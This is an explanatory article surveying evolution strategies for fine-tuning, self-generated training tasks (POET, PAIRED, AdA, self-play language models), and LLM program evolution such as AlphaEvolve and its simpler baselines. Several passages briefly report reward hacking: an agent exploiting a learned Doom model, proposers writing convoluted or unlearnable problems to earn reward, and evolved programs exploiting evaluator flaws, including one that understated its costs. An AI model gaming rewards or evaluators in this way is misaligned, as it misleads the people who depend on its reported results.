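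They also found that the two methods had moved the parameters in almost perpendicular directions. Even so, blending the two sets of parameters in different proportions usually produced models that worked about as well as either original, as you would expect on a broad plateau of similar performance.

Despite their similar scores, the ES and GRPO models differed on other tests. After training on four tasks in a row, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3. Scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The ES model's Countdown accuracy, averaged over three seeds, also fell from 74.5 percent right after training on that task to 64.9 percent after three more tasks, though the seeds differed widely.

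Ba and colleagues dispute that drift has to cause forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models largely kept their performance on tasks outside their training. The models also performed about as well on the trained task after the smallest weight changes were undone, which in three of the four models were over 90 percent of all changes. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier result to overfitting to a small training set. Both studies that found losses used only 200 training examples per task, which fits this explanation, but nobody has settled the question by varying only the amount of data. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, add that lost skills often come back later in training and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses.

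### One good answer or many

The best argument for ES may be variety. Suppose one model solves each of seven problems 90 percent of the time and never solves three others, while a second model solves each of the ten half the time. With one try per problem, the first averages 63 percent and the second 50. With 32 tries per problem, the first still solves only seven, while the second almost certainly solves all ten. This matters wherever a program can check answers, because then one correct attempt is enough.

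Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO using equal amounts of computation. They trained the first three models below on school mathematics and tested them on six tasks. They trained the last model on harder mathematics and gave it four tests. The figures are average percentages of problems solved.

| Model | One try: base / GRPO / ES | 32 tries: base / GRPO / ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
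| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

GRPO always scored higher with one try per question, and ES with 32. The gains over the base model are small, though, and ES barely changed the results of the 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the variety in answers may also be guessing. Almost half of the Llama model's gain at 32 tries came from GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, where 32 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer.

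*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using mathematics questions without answer options. It tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found the same advantage for ES with repeated tries. On three tests, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with ES solved 84 problems that the base model had failed, but failed 24 that the base model had solved. For a version trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 52 and 106. ES was also ahead when each model gave many answers and only the most common one was scored, so the extra variety wasn't only lucky guesses. However, Hayes and Qiu work in the same laboratory. The comparison for the larger models also used reinforcement-learning models published by other groups, so the training differed in more than the method.

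Using one method after the other sometimes helps. Ba and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with ES for the first half of training and GRPO for the second. It solved 52.3 percent of the problems with one try, close to the result for GRPO alone, and 79.2 percent with 32 tries, better than either method alone. The Llama model, trained in the same order, solved 76.5 percent with 32 tries, worse than with either method alone.

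## Can a system invent its own training problems?

A fixed set of training problems stops being useful once a system can solve them all. In GRPO, for example, if a language model's eight answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Problems are useful when the model solves them some of the time, and these become rarer as it improves.

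People can write harder problems, but that takes a lot of work, and some researchers would rather have the system generate its own. The generator has to produce problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for the learner, and keep adjusting their difficulty as the learner improves.

### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic system that invents its own training problems. The learners are simulated two-legged robots controlled by small neural networks, and the problems are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one robot that trains on it. It starts with flat ground and an untrained robot, then repeats four steps.

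1. Copy courses on which the robot already scores at least 200, and mutate the copies, for example by widening the gaps.
2. Discard any new course on which its robot scores below 50 or above 300. This is the minimal criterion. Among the rest, favour the most novel.
3. Train each robot on its own course with evolution strategies.
4. From time to time, test every robot on the other courses. If one does better than a course's own robot, put a copy of it there instead.

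When the list is full, each new course replaces the oldest one. A course counts as solved when a robot reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

The transfers in step 4 were essential, and POET solved none of the hardest class of courses without them. In one run, the robot on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET transferred the upright robot back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349, against 309 for the crouching robot after the same amount of training.

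Wang and colleagues also took courses that POET had solved and trained new robots on them from scratch. On three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Robots lost 100 points for falling over, so they learned to stop in front of the obstacles. Training that started on flat ground and gradually got harder also failed on the more difficult courses, even with as much computation as POET had used.

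This comparison favours POET, because the researchers picked the courses from those it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. Still, the result shows that a robot can learn some skills much more easily by practising on other courses first than by practising only on the final one.

The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps, so it could make only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) used a small evolving network to generate the ground, which allows almost any shape. It also measured novelty without a hand-picked behaviour descriptor, by comparing how the same robots rank on different courses. If robot A beats robot B on flat ground but loses to it among stumps, the stumps pose a different kind of challenge. Training directly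 on the later courses failed again, both with evolution strategies and with PPO, a common gradient-based method.

"Enhanced POET" introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to measure progress. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every robot from the run so far (the minimal criterion), and if the system eventually solves it. Suppose a run generates 100 courses, of which 40 are too easy for earlier robots and 35 are too hard for every robot. If the system later solves 20 of the remaining 25, ANNECS is 20.

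In the original POET, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it rose more slowly after 30,000 iterations but was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attributed the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn. They also expected the count to level off eventually, because a two-legged robot can only cross so many kinds of ground. ANNECS is a better measure than a count of new courses, but it counts a slightly longer jump as much as an entirely new skill.

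### Regret

POET's score limits of 50 and 300 were chosen by hand for one kind of robot. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a more general measure, regret, which is the best possible score on a task minus the learner's score. Since the best possible score is usually unknown, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the helper, to estimate it. Another network designs mazes, and the learner and the helper both try to solve them. The designer and the helper are rewarded for the helper's score minus the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for shrinking that difference.

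Here are four mazes with invented scores, where a faster solution scores higher.

| Maze | Helper | Student | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Short maze | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Long maze | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Maze with no way to the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only when the student fails might choose the maze with no way out, which teaches the student nothing. A designer that maximises regret chooses the short maze first, because the helper solves it quickly and the student usually fails. Once the student has mastered the short maze, the long maze has the highest regret, so the designer switches to it.

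Dennis and colleagues tested their students on mazes that people had drawn. The students solved a labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and another difficult maze in 18 percent. Students trained by a designer that was rewarded when they failed solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved the other maze. Students trained on randomly placed walls solved neither.

Regret comes with a theoretical guarantee. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* explains that, under certain conditions on the rewards, a student can solve every solvable level once it and the designer reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. However, training may never reach that equilibrium.

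Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can also stop too early. Suppose a maze's exit is behind one of two identical doors. Even a perfect student will sometimes try the wrong one, so some regret always remains. The designer may keep choosing this maze even though the student could still improve on others. With their algorithm, ReMiDi, the student keeps learning in such cases.

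Many later methods estimate regret without a helper. *TRACED* (2025) describes one estimate that uses the highest score the agent has achieved on the task so far. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that such estimates tracked the agent's success rate and not its regret, so agents spent much of their training on tasks they had already mastered. Its method instead chooses tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always.

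### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

DeepMind applied these ideas on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). An XLand task combines a world (the terrain and objects) with a game (the goal and rules). *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules that transform objects and can be hidden from the player. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together.

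This version allows over 10⁴⁰ tasks. DeepMind drew 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games from it (25 billion combinations) and trained an agent called AdA on them. AdA gets several tries at each task and remembers the earlier ones. Its parameters no longer change after training, so it has to work out hidden rules by experimenting. The training program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which worked far better than choosing tasks at random.

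On 30 new tasks designed by people, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players did, though lag may have lowered the humans' scores. It couldn't solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks did worse on new tasks.

The agent AdA was open-ended for about a month by Hughes and colleagues' definition. They attribute its levelling-off to the limited variety of tasks and the size of its network, and they think it would almost certainly have stopped producing anything new with ten times as much computation. AdA's training program also selected tasks from a ready-made pool rather than inventing them. Even 10⁴⁰ combinations contain only the kinds of object, goal and rule that the designers put in.

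### Interesting tasks and generated worlds

A task can be new and learnable but still pointless. A robot could learn to stop 1 metre from a wall, then 1.1 metres, then 1.2, and so on. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also invents the tasks. Given a few related tasks from an archive, it proposes a new one and writes the environment and the reward as code. The whole archive doesn't fit in the model's prompt, so a second step compares the new task with only the most similar archived ones and checks whether it is interestingly different. In principle, this allows any task that code can describe, but the simulator limits what can happen in practice.

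A learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, could remove the need for a hand-built simulator by letting an agent practise inside its predictions. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a level of the shooting game Doom, and the agent then did well in the real game. But when they made the model too predictable, the agent found movements that stopped the monsters from firing in the model but not in the real game.

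In 2024 Hughes and colleagues suggested combining world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie with learned rewards to generate an endless supply of tasks. Google DeepMind reported a first step towards this in November 2025, saying that its game-playing agent SIMA 2 had improved by practising in worlds generated by Genie 3. The result shows that generated worlds can be useful for training, but not that they can keep an agent learning for long.

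### Language models that write their own problems

Text and code are easier to generate than whole worlds. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model both to propose programming puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle is based on a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives the stated output, or write the program from examples. Python runs each proposed program twice to check that it works and gives the same result both times, and later checks the solver's answer.

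The system scores a proposed puzzle by having the solver try it several times. If the solver always or never succeeds, the proposer's reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of correct answers, so a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

The researchers gave the system one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores on human-written coding and mathematics tests, which were not used in training.

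| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. "Zero data" refers only to the puzzles, since the starting models had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code. Llama's gain was small, which suggests that the method depends heavily on what the starting model has already learned. Training on human-written problems improved Llama more, by 4.5 points.

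*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) takes the idea further by starting with two untrained networks. One writes programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict their output. The networks discovered recognisable mathematical sequences and learned to pick up patterns from examples in their input. The work is a proof of concept, not yet a replacement for training on human writing.

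Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of these, writing long research reports. A proposer sets research questions, a solver searches the web and writes several reports on each, and a judge compares the reports and lists criteria for scoring them. The judge also summarises the solver's weaknesses, which the proposer uses to write the next questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed open models of up to 32 billion parameters on three tests.

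During training, the solver's scores on human-written tasks rose while its scores on the proposer's tasks stayed level, which suggests that the proposer's tasks were getting harder. But the system was not fully self-sufficient, because half of the training tasks came from an existing dataset and the judge's parameters stayed fixed while its criteria changed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that a language model's competence limits its usefulness as a judge.

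### Why self-play stalls

The proposer in Piao and colleagues' system tended to write all its questions about the same topic until the researchers gave it varied combinations of earlier tasks to start from. The solver could also lose skills. When it practised only without its search tool, the reports it wrote with the tool improved at first and then got worse, so the researchers mixed practice with and without the tool. POET largely avoids forgetting by keeping a separate robot for each course, but then no single robot has all the skills.

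A proposer can also start repeating itself. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a language model sets problems for another. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically stopped improving or got worse after three rounds. The paper's own system keeps a record of earlier questions and penalises the proposer for repeating them, and it was still improving after five rounds. POET's archive of old courses also guards against repetition.

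Loss of variety can be hard to spot, because questions that use different words may still test the same thing. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that proposers stagnate early and that standard measures of word variety don't detect it. Keeping the questions varied raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter solver by 4.4 points.

A proposer can also learn to write problems that earn a high reward but teach very little, especially if it is rewarded when the solver's success rate is low. For example, a program might scramble its input and return a single digit. A solver guessing at random would be right about one time in ten, so the proposer would earn a reward of around 0.9.

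Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this kind of collapse in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof. They aimed to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one for the solver to practise on. When its reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the proposer increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements. Over 80 percent had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10 percent of the original problems. The solver had more practice problems it could solve, but made less progress on the original ones.

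Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a third copy of the language model that scores each practice problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score, so a convoluted problem gets a low reward even if it is hard. With the guide, the practice problems stayed similar in length and form to the originals for 200 rounds. A proposer could also learn to exploit the guide's scoring, but length and form can be checked without relying on the guide's scores. The guide still depended on the researchers, who repeatedly read the generated problems and adjusted its instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

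Keeping the proposer fixed also prevented the collapse, but the solver soon mastered every problem the proposer could produce. The solver can also cause training to stall. With one common training method, its answers became so uniform that it solved each problem either always or never, which left the proposer with no reward to learn from.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four tries at each. But by the time it overtook the large model, the small one had made 6.3 million attempts, counting those on practice problems, or about 1,900 for each original problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. It never solved 1,346 of the problems, and the new system solved almost a tenth of those, though it made twice as many attempts.

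The guide's contribution is less certain. Using fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would level off at solving 67.1 percent of the problems with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger. Even with the guide, the system would stop improving with about a third of the problems unsolved, by the same estimate.

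## How do language models evolve programs, and does the evolution do the work?

Unlike self-play, which changes the language model itself, program evolution usually leaves the model unchanged and uses search to improve a piece of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) built the best-known program-evolution system, AlphaEvolve, at Google DeepMind.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles can have different sizes but may not overlap, and the aim is to maximize the sum of their radii.

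1. **Task.** The user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program. Say it draws 26 equal circles on a grid of six by five, each with a radius of 1/12, for a total of 2.17. The user also writes the evaluator, which runs a program, checks that the circles are valid and adds up their radii.
2. **Archive.** AlphaEvolve stores the program with its score. As the archive grows, it can keep its variety by using a MAP-Elites grid, or by splitting into islands, which are populations that evolve separately.
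3. **Parent choice.** The search picks a parent from the archive, usually one of the better programs, and a few others as inspiration.
4. **Prompt.** It combines the task description, the parent's code, the other programs and their scores into a prompt.
5. **Edit.** A language model proposes a change to the code. For example, it might put 25 circles of radius 0.1 on a five-by-five grid and squeeze the last one into a gap between four others, where a radius of 0.041 fits.
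6. **Staged scoring.** The evaluator starts with easy tests and gives the harder ones only to programs that pass. Composio's *AlphaEvolve* calls this an evaluation cascade. It matters most when a full test takes hours. The new packing is valid and scores 2.54.
7. **Return to the archive.** The new program joins the archive and can become a parent.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as measures that can keep the archive varied. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), two language models write the programs, with the fast Gemini Flash supplying many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplying fewer but better ones.

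In most of the mathematical work, the evolved program searches for an answer rather than writing one down as in step 5. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes giving each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that search broadly tend to do best at first, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later, so a record may come from several quite different programs used one after another.

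Georgiev and colleagues also suggest that searching through programs can work better than changing the construction directly, because many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while the many messy, nearly good ones mostly don't. A search through short programs may therefore skip many of the places where a direct search gets stuck.

### From Evolution through Large Models to AlphaEvolve

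The approach owes a lot to Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who invented novelty search. In 2022 they and colleagues at OpenAI published *Evolution through Large Models*. They used a language model to mutate Python programs that built simulated walking robots, and stored the results with MAP-Elites. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, which they then used to train a model to design robots for particular terrain.

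Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023. It found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain grid without any three lying on a line. AlphaEvolve extended the method to much longer programs. Georgiev and colleagues list the main differences between the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
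|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Larger language models | No benefit | Better results |

FunSearch was expensive. One of its mathematical constructions took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing (Smith, 2026, *The Little Scientist*).

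Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve, released in September 2025, to need far fewer programs. It discards proposed code too similar to the programs it already has, and it learns during the run which of several language models produces the most useful edits. OpenEvolve is a free imitation of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine at matched budgets.

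### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when each entry is a block of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be split into blocks six times, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁶ to 48⁶, or by 12 percent. On real chips, additions and memory access can easily cancel this gain. Abraham Waksman had already published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970, but it relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which isn't true of blocks. A month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet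 and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve evolved an optimisation program over 15 mutations, and that program used gradients to find the multiplication method, so the result is due partly to gradients.

AlphaEvolve's practical results come from Google's own computing. It wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had used the rule for over a year by May 2025. Another program sped up an important calculation in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. These are Google's figures, and they compare the new code with the old code, not with what engineers or a simpler search would have achieved with the same effort.

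Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then studied 67 problems in more detail. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. In one case it found a general construction, a second AI system proved that the construction worked, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

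Georgiev and colleagues think that experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with conventional methods, and that its main advantage is that it can tackle many problems without an expert on each. It works best when small improvements raise the score smoothly, and it sometimes struggles otherwise. On several problems it failed to reach the known record.

They usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

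By late 2026, AlphaEvolve was a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private trial for Google Cloud customers in December 2025. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) reported that Google opened AlphaEvolve to all Cloud customers on July 9, 2026. Google supplies the language models, the archive and the program that writes the prompts. Customers must supply the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

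Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists the system's results from its first year. Google uses it regularly to design its AI chips. It reduced unnecessary storage writes in the Spanner database by 20 percent and improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. The delivery company FM Logistic used it to find routes 10.4 percent more efficient than its previous ones.

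Similar results no longer require Google's resources. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to study how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold if no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine of their intersections. They settled three cases exactly, for $15 to $30 each. But on seven other cases with known answers, the search found the right number in only four.

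### Does plain sampling work as well?

These results show that the whole system works, but not which part is responsible. A good language model, a reliable evaluator and a few thousand attempts might find the same programs without evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests this by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods.

| Method | Does the model see earlier programs? | Do scores decide which ones? |
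|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | No | No |
| Sequential sampling | Yes, three random ones that ran without errors | No |
| ShinkaEvolve | Yes | Yes |

All three methods return the highest-scoring program at the end. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times. In sequential sampling, the model writes 20 programs, is shown three of them when asked for the next 20, and continues for ten generations before starting again. This is close to evolutionary search because new programs build on old ones, but a low-scoring program is as likely to become a parent as a high-scoring one.

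Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two others, while sequential sampling matched it on two and beat it on four. Here are five of the nine problems.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
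| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling did slightly worse. These simpler methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem instead of about ten, because they can write many programs at once. One of the researchers, Risi, works at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. They also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive with its default settings. But they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have affected some of these results.

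The clearest contrary case is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, and none of the $20 searches came close. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, which Google hasn't published, and more expert knowledge to work with. The result shows that a $20 search can fall far short of the best known answer, but it is weak evidence for evolution, because ShinkaEvolve is also evolutionary and did worst of all.

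On the uncertainty inequality, every method stopped at 0.3521, compared with the old record of 0.3523. The original setup described each candidate solution, a curve, with only a few adjustable numbers. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more of them and rescaled the formula to avoid rounding errors. With the same budget, all three methods then reached 0.3482. These human changes to the setup improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search within the original one.

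This is a problem for the claim that program evolution is open-ended. A programming language can express any computation, but these searches did not change the description of the problem, and in this case that description limited them.

Gideoni and colleagues found similar results on other tasks. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system made for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult scheduling and routing-style problems, with each method limited to writing 50 programs.

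### Seeds and iterations

Many papers compare systems by running each only once. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable that is by running three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 seeds (independent runs) per system and task and 200 iterations per seed. From these runs they calculated the expected best score for any number of seeds.

| System | Cloudcast, 1 seed | Cloudcast, 40 seeds | Heilbronn, 1 seed | Heilbronn, 40 seeds |
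|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

The Cloudcast task is to send data to many data centres at low cost. The Heilbronn task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Higher scores are better on both. On Cloudcast, EvoX is the worst system with one seed and the best with 40. On Heilbronn, it overtakes AdaEvolve. The Heilbronn result is more reliable, because a later check found that a leading EvoX program on Cloudcast had understated its costs.

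Rankings can reverse like this when one system is steadier than another. Suppose the first always scores 60, while the second scores 50 nine times out of ten and 90 the tenth time. With one seed each, the first system wins 90 percent of the time. With 40 seeds each, the second has a 98.5 percent chance of scoring 90 at least once, which would beat the first system's best score. Both rankings are correct, one for single runs and the other for the best of 40, so a user who can run a system only once should prefer the steadier one.

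The best way to divide a fixed budget between seeds and iterations also varied. On a task about running language models efficiently, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each.

### Comparing by tokens

In October 2026 the same group (Oved, Pony and colleagues) published a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, on what each attempt costs. Companies charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. In an evolutionary search, each prompt contains the program to be changed and some of the archive, and both tend to grow during the run. An independent sample needs only the task description. The group measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens for each evolved program and 4,000 to 6,000 for each independent one. About 570 independent samples cost as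 much as 100 evolved programs.

They therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. They also removed programs that had exploited flaws in the evaluators. The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's, so 1.05 means evolution scored 5 percent higher. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | A second language model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
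| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Running language models | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution did at most 5 percent better than sampling on 12 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and on one of those 12 sampling was slightly ahead. On the other three, which all used the Heilbronn task, evolution did 23 to 28 percent better. Oved and colleagues conclude that most of evolution's apparent advantage came from unfair accounting.

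That conclusion seems too strong. With the exploits removed, evolution led by 5 percent or less on 11 of the 15 pairs when each side got the same number of programs. Counting tokens is still right, but it only raised that to 12 pairs and lowered the average lead from 9 to 7 percent.

A lead of a few percent can also be important. In circle packing, a 4 percent lead is about 0.1 in the sum of the radii. AlphaEvolve's record beat the previous one by less than 0.002, so a mathematician looking for records would care a great deal about such a lead. Someone choosing a rule for a data centre might care about 1 percent, as Google cared about 0.7 percent.

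The results also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead was 30 percent, and its lead on Cloudcast went from roughly zero to more than 50 percent. The comparison also slightly favours sampling, because it had to end when the 8,000 independent samples per task ran out. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving but evolution had not, so evolution's lead would probably have grown with a larger budget.

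Oved and colleagues think evolution helps on the Heilbronn problem because good solutions can be improved repeatedly. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On their version of the problem, independent sampling reached 0.0334, while sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365 without choosing parents by score. The benefit may therefore come more from building on earlier programs than from elaborate ways of choosing them.

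### Leaving out the evolutionary framework

If the benefit comes from building on earlier work, an ordinary coding agent might do that without being told to evolve programs. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, and asked it to keep improving the program. Claude Code beat the best published results on all three test problems, though sometimes by tiny amounts. In circle packing, it scored 2.63598844, and the previous best was 2.63598308.

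In circle packing, the agent stopped at 2.50 until the researchers told it the record and said they believed it could do better. It also searched the web, where it found a discussion of a better optimisation method, and it ran for 17 to 40 hours per problem. Comparing it with published systems is therefore unfair. Over those hours, the agent also started to behave rather like an evolutionary search. On one problem it saved more than 110 promising solutions in a folder and launched 174 background jobs, many of them to improve its best solutions so far. But it kept losing track of what it had tried. On another problem it tested the same unsuccessful method more than 15 times, which a proper archive could have helped to prevent.

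Smith's experiment suggests something similar. His agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, write the code, test it and explain any difference. It wrote a good program for finding patterns in DNA. He then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. Seven of his ten versions did no better than asking the same model for complete programs and keeping the best one. The full procedure did worse than that and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version was a simple loop that showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

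The language model's contribution still seems substantial. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder one, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in occasional calls to a cheaper model sometimes worked better than using only the best one, perhaps because the weaker model produced different ideas.

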